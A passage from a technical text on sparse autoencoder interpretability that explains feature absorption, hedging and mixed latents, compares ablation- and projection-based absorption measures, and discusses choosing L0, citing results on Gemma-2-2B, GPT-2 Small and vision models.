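The two measures changed differently with width. On the CLIP bird data, the matching score of Top-K autoencoders rose up to 2,048 latents, but their perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching improved with width and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. The perturbation score rose to about the same point and then declined for Top-K and BatchTopK. For JumpReLU, it declined only at 4,096, and Matryoshka autoencoders did best at 2,048. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best compromise. A plausible explanation is that the larger dictionaries matched more labels through cues that the edits left unchanged.

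That conclusion does not justify recommending a specific dictionary size, because the best size varied with the data and the type of autoencoder, and all of these dictionaries are tiny compared with those for language models. The edits are also imperfect. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. The method can only detect labelled attributes, so it gives no credit for a latent that represents an unlabelled one.

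### When to treat a group as the feature

Suppose the second latent in the mathematics example fires on 145 of the 150 missed statistics texts and adds 10 false positives. The pair has a recall of 0.955 and a precision of 0.905, and F1 rises from 0.85 to 0.93. More importantly, recall on statistics rises from 0.40 to 0.98. If these figures hold on new texts, the pair is a better feature for mathematics than either latent alone, and a monitor should use both.

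The case is this strong because the group is small and its parts have names. As the number of latents k grows, the group becomes an ordinary linear probe. Half a dozen latents for recognisable subtypes still give a readable account of a concept, whereas thirty that happen to raise F1 are just a classifier. A report of the group's score should therefore include the group's size, the score of the best single latent, and the score of a probe on the original activations.

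When the parts have no names, as with position in GPT-2 Small, the group may work as a detector, but we have no reason to expect it to cover new cases. A direction computed from labels is then the better choice. Makelov and colleagues compute this direction by averaging the activations over all sentences with a given value of the attribute and subtracting the overall average. Over-splitting may matter less for editing a single sentence, because only the latents active on that sentence need to change. In their Top-K autoencoders, swapping two latents per sentence, chosen separately for each sentence, worked about as well as editing with the labelled directions.

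For some concepts, a group of latents is the natural choice. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. Each latent tends to cover only part of such a shape. On a similar curve for years, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that some latents responded to particular decades and others to the final digit. One latent may be the right feature for "Tuesday", but "day of the week" needs the whole group. Comparing decoder directions does not always identify the group's members. In Llama 3.1 8B, that method failed to separate the latents for days, colours and temperatures, while statistics on which latents fire together succeeded.

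## General features that fail on specific cases

Absorption follows no obvious rule, unlike the split between lowercase and uppercase L. A general latent does not fire on certain instances of its concept, and on those instances a narrower latent carries the general direction along with its own. For example, a latent for "starts with S" can fail to fire on the word "short", though nothing about the concept suggests that it would. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, call these exceptions seemingly arbitrary.

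### The word "short"

Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is the latent for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. The autoencoder has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. When Chanin and colleagues ran it on a prompt containing several words that begin with S, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short", although the model can name that word's first letter.

Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, so a researcher who looked at its top examples would probably label it "short" and not think about spelling. But its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other words.

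This overlap does not prove that the model uses latent 1085 to spell. To test that, Chanin and colleagues used ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that only the ablation could change the output. Their measure was

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where g_l is the model's logit for the letter l (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and y is the correct letter. Ablating latent 1085 changed m by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by even 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

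The effect could still have come from another part of latent 1085's direction. For example, the latent might encode which word is present, and later layers might compute the first letter from that. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the component along the probe direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect. The latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, so the removed component accounts for about 1.4% of the latent direction's squared length, but it was responsible for nearly all of the effect on the answer.

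### Why training favours absorption

The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of a parent concept and its child. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is f₁ when the parent occurs alone, f₁ + f₂ when both occur, and zero otherwise. Chanin and colleagues consider autoencoders with one latent for each concept, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The child latent has encoder weights f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

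| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes these autoencoders. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both concepts occur and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The latent values add up to 2 − δ in the first case and 1 in the second, which gives an average cost of

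$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent never fires when the child is present. If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, then p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

This calculation overstates the saving for many autoencoders. The child's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²), and the penalty above does not charge for the extra length. If decoder directions must have length 1, the child latent needs a value of √(1 + δ²) to give the same reconstruction, and the cost becomes

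$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

A penalty that multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction gives the same formula. The penalty still falls over the whole range of δ, because √(1 + δ²) rises more slowly than δ. At δ = 1 it is 0.05 × √2 + 0.20, or about 0.27. One latent pointing along the diagonal reaches f₁ + f₂ over a distance of √2, whereas separate steps along f₁ and f₂ cover a distance of 2.

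The derivation shows that absorption lowers the loss within this family of autoencoders, but not that training will produce it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on synthetic data with four perpendicular true features. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing in the child's presence, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents still matched their features. The autoencoder had one latent for each feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain this result.

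At the frequencies used above, the parent latent in this experiment has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 1, so all of its top examples would be correct. The child latent fires on exactly the right inputs, so its fault is visible only in its decoder direction.

Top-K autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still help them. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK autoencoder, which they limited to an average of two active latents per input over a batch. The data had 12 true features. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% of inputs each, so an average input contained 2.14 features. With full absorption, an average input needs only 1.90 active latents, which is within the limit. The trained autoencoder showed a clear absorption pattern.

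In a language model, a parent such as "starts with S" has thousands of children, and a wider autoencoder has latents for more of them. We should therefore expect absorption to increase with width and sparsity, and Chanin and colleagues found that it does in Gemma Scope. They also found absorption in every other autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates varied widely by letter.

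### Partial absorption

Features in a real network probably vary in strength, which causes errors under full absorption. At δ = 1, the child latent always adds the same amount of the parent direction for a given strength of the child. If the parent is weaker than usual, that amount is too large, and the parent latent cannot correct it because latent values are never negative. With a smaller δ, the parent latent can adjust for more of this variation. When the child has strength 1 and the parent has strength s, the parent latent's value is s − δ, or zero if s is below δ.

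Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in their synthetic data and recorded these values:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. With δ = 0.78, the formulas for decoder directions of length 1 predict values of 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for the parent latent and 1.27 for the child latent, which closely match the table. If language models behave the same way, a general latent may fire on a word in one context and miss the same word in another only because the parent direction is slightly weaker there.

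Absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another experiment, where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent's value was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred, so absorption was weaker. When the child occurred alone, its latent wrongly added some of the parent direction to the reconstruction. This error reduces the benefit of strong absorption.

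Latents in Gemma-2-2B overlap much more loosely than in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues examined a Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its main latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with S. Typically, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent did not begin with the relevant letter, so few of these latents represented a strict subset of that letter's tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted any positive value as firing, so some of those tokens may have activated the latents only weakly. Even so, a strict hierarchy explains only part of the absorption in real autoencoders.

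### Measuring absorption by ablation

To count cases like "short", Chanin and colleagues turned their ablation experiment into a measure with five steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
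3. For each token, estimate how much m would fall if each active latent were set to zero. To save computation, the estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to a latent as its value goes from zero to its actual level.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
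5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well as 1.0, and that nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 would do. The cosine test is a weak filter on its own, because in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma-2-2B, more than a tenth of random directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The test is meant to rule out unrelated latents with little computation, and the size of the ablation effect provides most of the evidence.

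The measure works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model produces its answer. In later layers, changing a latent at the word's position has little effect on the answer, whether or not absorption has occurred.

The measure also misses two kinds of absorption in the earlier layers. If two latents share the S direction equally, neither has a lead of 1.0, so the token does not count. Partial absorption does not count either, because a main latent still fires. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard the result as a conservative estimate. They designed the measure to show that absorption exists, and for that purpose missing cases is better than counting false ones.

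Another limitation is that the model must be able to do the task and answer in one token. First-letter tasks meet these requirements well, but tasks for many other concepts do not.

### Measuring absorption by projection

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, avoids the ablation. Its measure asks how much of the concept's direction each latent contributes. For an activation x, a probe direction p, and a latent with value a_i and decoder direction v_i, the contribution is

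$$\frac{a_i\,(v_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

Suppose the activation for "short" has a projection of 10 on the probe direction, and the "short" latent has a value of 50. If the latent's decoder direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, the latent contributes 50 × 0.12 = 6, or 60% of the projection.

Zhang and colleagues apply the measure as follows, with the thresholds in the third step taken from SAEBench:

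1. Start with the latent whose encoder weights are closest to the probe direction. From the 20 closest latents, add up to ten more, each only if it raises the group's F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these main latents fires.
3. Count a token as absorbed if another active latent has a decoder cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and contributes at least 40% of the projection.
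4. Divide by the number of test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

SAEBench reports two absorption scores, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes as follows. Full absorption counts cases where all the main latents are below a threshold and another latent supplies much of the direction. Mean absorption measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents do not account for the whole direction, so it can also detect partial absorption.

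The projection measure is fast, works at any layer, and doesn't require the model to perform a task. But it cannot show that the model uses the contribution it measures. A latent with a very large value can contribute a substantial share even if its direction overlaps with the probe only by chance. The measure also depends on the probe. If the probe for mathematics has partly learned to detect digits, a latent for digits will appear to carry the mathematics direction. And if five latents contribute 20% each, none of them reaches the 40% threshold. Chanin and colleagues suggest adding up the contributions of several latents, but they see no principled way to choose how many to allow.

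Both measures can also miss absorption because of how they select the main latents. Any latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 can become a main latent, so a narrow latent that takes over a large part of a concept counts as part of a split. Only tokens that all the main latents miss can then count as absorbed, so the absorption rate can be low even when the most general latent does not cover the concept.

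### Tests beyond spelling

Most of the evidence on absorption comes from first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the projection measure to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took natural occurrences of these concepts from the Pile, a large collection of text, and tested autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

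The best of the three standard designs compared had a mean absorption of 46.4% across the families. The paper's own design, in which each unit is a group of six directions instead of one, had 23.9%. On first letters, full absorption was 8.7% for the paper's design and 21.4% for the best standard design.

The family scores suggest that absorption is common outside spelling, but they are hard to interpret. Mean absorption counts contributions from other latents even when a main latent fires, so it may include ordinary splitting, especially for circular concepts such as weekdays and months. The comparison between designs also depends on what counts as a unit. For the families, Dalili and Mahdavi count a whole group's contribution together in their design but count each standard latent separately. When they reduced the group size from six to two, mean absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best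 standard design. Larger groups may separate concepts better, or they may score better only because more of a concept's direction fits within one unit. The first-letter comparison avoids this problem because it scores every direction separately, and their design did better there too.

Jakub Dvořák compared the two measures in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. He began by replicating the first-letter results with Gemma Scope autoencoders of about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate averaged 0.032 and rose from 0.010 at an L0 of 445 to 0.127 at an L0 of 22. Last letters gave a similar curve.

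He then tested whether a token begins with a capital letter. With his version of the projection measure, he looked for a single latent that contributes at least three times as much as any other.

| Test of capitalisation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Projection measure | 0.12 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Projection measure, random directions | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Ablation measure, Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 727 tokens | not given |
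| Ablation measure, Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0–0.011 |

The projection measure detected a little absorption, but the ablation measure didn't detect any. Spelling scored 0.53 on the same projection test. That is far above the average rate of 0.032, apparently because this test covers only tokens that are candidates for absorption.

Dvořák ruled out several simple explanations for the zero absorption rate on capitalisation. Gemma-2-9B could do the task, identifying capitalised words with 91% accuracy. At the same layer and L0, the ablation measure found absorption in spelling at a rate of 0.045. When he lowered the model's spelling accuracy to about 90%, to match its accuracy on capitalisation, the absorption rate for spelling was still between about 0.017 and 0.035.

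He thinks the autoencoder probably spreads capitalisation over several latents, because capitalisation is common and occurs with many other properties. If so, a latent that seems dominant by projection may partly reflect geometric overlap rather than a substitute that the model uses. But the same spreading could also make the ablation measure underestimate absorption, because if several latents jointly replace the general one, ablating any one of them may have only a small effect. The disagreement shows that the measures are not interchangeable, but not which of them is right about capitalisation.

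Dvořák lists several other limitations. The effect is small. Capitalisation is the only non-spelling property for which he had enough data, as common suffixes and words in all capitals gave him only 9 to 33 tokens each. He tested one family of models and one family of autoencoders, and he has no example in which relying on the projection measure led to a wrong conclusion about a model.

In his spelling experiments, the ablation measure rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection measure stayed at about 0.60. Comparing two language models by ablation could therefore show a difference in absorption when the real difference is in task accuracy.

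### Does the parent fire when the child does?

A simpler test is to measure how often the parent latent fires on inputs where a child latent fires:

$$P(\text{parent fires} \mid \text{child fires}).$$

If the child's concept implies the parent's, this probability should be close to 1, but full absorption would bring it close to 0. The calculation needs a list of parent and child latents, but no ablations or projections.

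Zhang and colleagues measured it for first letters in Gemma-2-2B. They counted a latent as a child of a letter if at least half of its training tokens start with that letter and it is not one of the letter's main latents. The table gives averages over letters for five autoencoders.

| Autoencoder | Parent fires when child fires | Letter's tokens on which only a child fires | Parent's precision | Parent's F1 |
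|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, about 4,000 latents, L0 40 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Top-K, about 65,000 latents, L0 40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Top-K, about 65,000 latents, L0 160 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Top-K, about 65,000 latents, L0 640 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Standard, about 65,000 latents, L0 187 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

As L0 rises in the three wide Top-K autoencoders, the parent latent's coverage of the children rises from 0.41 to 0.99, but its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.16. At an L0 of 640, the parent latent fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters. Its near-perfect coverage therefore mostly reflects how often it fires, so coverage is informative only alongside precision.

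The narrow autoencoder shows why the probability alone does not measure the amount of absorption. Its parent latents failed to fire about a third of the time when a child latent fired, but only 2% of a letter's tokens activated a child and no parent. The autoencoder has about 4,000 latents, so it probably has few children for each letter, and the parents' failures affect few tokens.

The third column is a measure of absorption that needs only labels and activations. Across the Top-K autoencoders, it had a correlation of 0.975 with the projection measure. It may therefore be useful for concepts where a probe is hard to train, although Zhang and colleagues checked the agreement only on first letters. Recall would not be an adequate substitute. The share of a letter's tokens that the parent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with absorption, compared with 0.95 for the share that the parent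 missed and another latent took over. Some standard autoencoders with an L0 below about 50 had no latent for a given letter. Their main latents fired on as little as 9% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why the parents did not fire. In a Top-K autoencoder, a latent with a positive value is still inactive if at least K others have larger values. With K = 20, the parent's value before the cut-off was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent, so the encoder usually did respond to the letter. But the parent often ranked far below the cut-off. With K at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not have restored it. The value before the cut-off might still be useful for detecting the concept, but its precision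 would have to be tested separately.

This differs from the synthetic case, where the child's direction pushes the parent latent's value down to zero. Zhang and colleagues also found that parent and child encoder weights were nearly perpendicular, but this does not rule out the same mechanism on a larger scale. The cosine between them is about −0.71 in the derivation with one child and δ = 1, but with 100 mutually perpendicular children, the cosine between the parent's weights and each child's would be only about −0.10.

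### Soft absorption in vision models

Grandien and colleagues apply the same conditional probability to images and call it activation implication. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a recent Google model that accepts images. They had no labelled hierarchy, so they looked for pairs of latents in which one fired on nearly all the images that activated the other. For CLIP and DINOv2, they searched 500,000 images and scored the pairs on another 500,000.

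A pair was included only if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. High activation implication is therefore partly a result of how the pairs were selected. A pair like "starts with S" and "short" would be excluded because "short" fires without "starts with S". For an ordinary Top-K autoencoder on CLIP, about a third of the latents were in the hierarchy. The scores are weak evidence of how often absorption stops a parent from firing, but they can show what happens to the parent's strength when it does fire.

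Grandien and colleagues expect evidence for a parent concept, such as tennis, to be at least as strong, on average, as evidence for a child concept, such as a tennis serve, and to grow with it. If the parent feature weakens as the child feature gets stronger, they call it soft absorption. Two scores measure how well features meet these expectations. Activation dominance is the share of inputs where the parent's value is at least as large as the child's, out of those where both fire. Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent's value and the largest value among its children, on inputs where at least one child fires.

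The formulas for partial absorption predict this pattern. If the child's strength is c and the parent's is s, the parent latent's value is s − δc when that is positive. So if s and c vary independently, the parent latent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger, even though the parent concept is no weaker.

Top-K autoencoders scored low on both dominance and correlation. Two Matryoshka designs, which train the autoencoder at several sizes or sparsity levels at once, did better on the co-activation scores overall but still showed soft absorption. Another design builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder, so child features fire consistently with their parent features, but the strengths of the two had little correlation, and the child features were often no more specific than their parents. The main trends were similar for all three image models.

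Low scores can have causes other than absorption. Grandien and colleagues point out that a picture of an egg can give strong evidence for "egg" and weaker evidence for "chicken", so they apply the scores only to averages. Different latents may also have values on different scales. This affects dominance directly, and it can affect the correlation because the largest value may come from a different child on each image. A check on synthetic data with known strengths would help separate these effects from absorption.

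### Checking the mathematics latent

In the invented test set, the second latent fires on 145 of the 150 statistics texts that the mathematics latent misses. Adding the second latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, so the two latents would probably count as a split under both standard measures. Together they miss only 45 of the 1,000 mathematical texts, so the measured absorption rate could not be much above 5%, even though the mathematics latent alone misses 60% of the statistics texts.

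The gap shows up in the conditional probability that the mathematics latent fires on a statistics text, given that the second latent does. Suppose the second latent also fires on 95 of the 100 statistics texts that the mathematics latent detects. It then fires on 240 statistics texts in all, so the conditional probability is 95/240, or about 40%.

The researcher can test whether the second latent carries the general direction by measuring its contribution along the mathematics probe on the 145 texts and comparing the result with random directions. A large contribution is evidence of absorption. If it is no larger than for random directions, the second latent may represent statistics without representing it as mathematics.

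The researcher can also test whether the model uses that contribution, for instance by asking it whether each text is mathematical while ablating the second latent on every token. If the answers change, the researcher should repeat the ablation after removing the probe direction from the latent, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". If they do not change, the model may not have used the contribution, or other latents may have provided enough evidence.

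## One feature that covers several concepts

A latent can also be too broad. It may fire on inputs outside its concept, or its direction may include part of another concept. In the invented test set, the mathematics latent fires on 90 of the 1,000 negatives. Suppose 70 of those 90 are physics texts. The researcher needs to know why the latent responds to both physics and mathematics before relabelling it or replacing the autoencoder.

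### Three causes of merging

A latent can combine unrelated concepts, as in Zhang and Wang's example of Socrates and Los Angeles. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) estimates this sharing by listing the most active latents for each concept and measuring how much the lists overlap. The lists overlapped less for two autoencoders, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, than for the language model's own neurons, but some overlap remained. The measure probably overstates how often latents combine unrelated concepts, since a latent for animals belongs on the lists for both dogs and cats.

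A latent can also mix concepts that tend to occur together, such as physics and mathematics. This is the best-understood cause, and it follows from how autoencoders are trained.

Finally, an autoencoder can have only one latent for a whole family of concepts. If it has a latent for mathematics but none for algebra or geometry, the mathematics latent is too broad only when it is tested as a feature for one of those branches.

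### Why a shortage of latents mixes concepts

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are true features, its latents take on parts of correlated features. They call this hedging.

A small example shows why. Take the parent f₁ and child f₂ from the derivation of absorption, where the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁. This time the autoencoder has only one latent, which uses the same unit direction in its encoder and decoder:

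$$v = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2.$$

At θ = 0 the latent represents the parent alone. The average squared reconstruction error is

$$E(\theta) = p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At θ = 0 the error is p₁₁, because the latent reconstructs the parent perfectly and the child not at all. The slope there is −2p₁₁, so tilting the latent slightly towards the child lowers the error whenever the two ever occur together. The error is lowest where

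$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

With the frequencies used for absorption, p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₁₁ = 0.05, the best angle is about 13 degrees. The latent then points along 0.97f₁ + 0.23f₂, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent reconstructs the parent slightly less accurately on every input but recovers part of the child when the child is present. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder at these frequencies, its latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the predicted ratio of 0.24.

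A stronger sparsity penalty does not fix this. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding some of the child's direction does not make the latent fire any more often. In plots of the loss for penalty weights of 0 and 0.1, both minima lay between the two features.

This latent fires on exactly the parent's inputs, so with a cut-off of zero its precision and recall are both 1. The mixing affects only its direction and strength. Its value is 0.97 when the parent occurs alone and 1.20 when the child is also present. The top examples would therefore all contain the child, and a researcher who read only those would name the latent too narrowly. Absorption instead lowers the parent latent's value when the child is present.

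| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty or limit |
| Latents available | One concept has no latent of its own | Both concepts have latents |
| Relation between the concepts | Any correlation | One implies, or nearly implies, the other |
| Worse when the autoencoder is | Narrow | Wide |
| Where the mixing appears | Encoder and decoder alike | Parent's encoder and child's decoder |
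| Parent latent when the child is present | Stronger | Weaker or silent |

Narrowing an autoencoder reduces absorption but increases hedging, so it is hard to avoid both. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same problem because their inner levels are very narrow.

Chanin and colleagues also trained one-latent autoencoders on features with no parent–child relation. When the features were independent, the latent represented only f₁. The decoder's constant term contained f₂, with a length of 0.2, equal to f₂'s frequency. When f₂ was twice as likely with f₁ as without it, the latent mixed in some f₂ at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A strong penalty helps here because f₂ can occur alone, and a latent that includes f₂ also fires on those inputs.

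When the features were negatively correlated, the latent gained a negative component of f₂, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. A negative component weakens the latent on inputs that contain both features, which can lower recall if the cut-off is above zero, but it does not cause extra firing.

Autoencoders with two latents recovered both features correctly under either correlation, even with a weak penalty, so correlation alone was not enough to cause mixing.

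None of this explains why one latent would respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If two concepts never occur together, a single latent with no constant term reconstructs best when it points in the direction of the more common one. Superposition in the model itself is one possible explanation, since a latent for one concept may also respond to another whose direction overlaps with it.

### Hedging in language models

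The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If a latent contains part of a concept that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that concept should remove that part from the original latent. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents, to separate the effect of adding latents from the effect of extra training.

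Let δ_i be the difference between the two versions of old latent i's decoder direction. The hedging degree for L old latents is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{new latents})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{random latents})\rVert\Big),$$

where Proj is the part of δ_i that lies in the space spanned by the given latents' directions. Subtracting the result for random latents removes the overlap expected by chance. The researchers used decoder directions because absorption, in their account, changes a parent latent's encoder and leaves its decoder alone.

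They applied the measure to autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and used Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Hedging was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as width increased but did not reach zero even at 65,536. L0 had a much smaller effect, although BatchTopK autoencoders with very low L0 showed more hedging.

In one case study, researchers added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and it fired on links to CSS files (style sheets) in HTML code. The old latent that changed most in the opposite direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. Because "rel" can also link other kinds of file, the old latent had apparently contained a CSS component that it lost when CSS got its own latent.

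The trend with width is convincing, but the absolute values mean little, because they rise with the number of latents added, up to about 250. The measure may also count some ordinary splitting. If a new latent takes over half of an old latent's inputs, the old latent's direction will shift towards the half it keeps, even if the network treats all those inputs as one concept. The study covers only small language models and no very wide autoencoders.

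### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have enough latents and still mix concepts if too few of them may be active at once. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a simple way to see this. They assume that concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1 and that each latent's direction is a sum of concept directions. If every latent stands for one concept, then

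$$L_0 + \text{reconstruction error} = \text{average number of concepts per input}.$$

Suppose an average input contains three concepts and L0 is 2. An autoencoder whose latents each stand for one concept must have an error of at least 1. A latent that stands for two concepts can lower this error, because it reconstructs both while counting as one active latent. The reduction is largest for concepts that often occur together.

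*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training does produce such mixtures. Its smallest experiment used five true features, with an average of two present per input. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When the researchers set L0 to 1.8 and started from this correct solution, training moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the feature they were all correlated with, but none of one another. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in a negative amount of it.

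A larger experiment used 50 randomly correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. When L0 is too high, many different sets of latents can reconstruct the data well, so training is less likely to find the right one.

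At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports a similar result for 20 features, about five of which are present at a time. With four latents active, the mixed latents had an error of 0.42 and the correct ones 0.53. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which favours autoencoders with mixed latents if that L0 is too low.

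Raising L0 later in training does not fully correct the errors caused by starting too low. On the 50-feature data, an autoencoder whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end of training, while one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features.

### Choosing L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in an average input to a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating a suitable L0 from the decoder directions. Most clean latents should be nearly perpendicular to an arbitrary activation, because their concepts are absent from it. Mixed latents overlap with more activations because they contain pieces of many concepts.

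The diagnostic works as follows:

1. Take a batch of b activations and subtract the decoder's constant term from each.
2. Compute the projection of every activation on every latent's decoder direction.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest, and take the one at position n·b.
4. Repeat for autoencoders trained at different values of L0, and look for the L0 where this number is lowest.

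The value of n must be well above any plausible L0, so that the chosen projection belongs to a latent that should be inactive. In the 50-feature data, the number was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. A simpler alternative, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, was also lowest there.

The researchers then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the number rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. K-sparse probes, tested on more than 100 classification tasks, also performed best at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most autoencoders in use have an L0 that is too low.

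There is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but the figure of 200 is less certain. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B reached its lowest point somewhere in a long, nearly flat stretch, so the researchers relied on the bend where the curve starts to rise. They also chose n partly based on which value gave the best results. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, the best average F1 for single latents came at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer.

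There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Shi and colleagues note that even on synthetic data, scores based on decoder directions and those based on when latents fire are best at different L0 values. A researcher interested in one concept should therefore compare precision and recall for that concept at several L0 values.

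### When one parent is cheaper than its children

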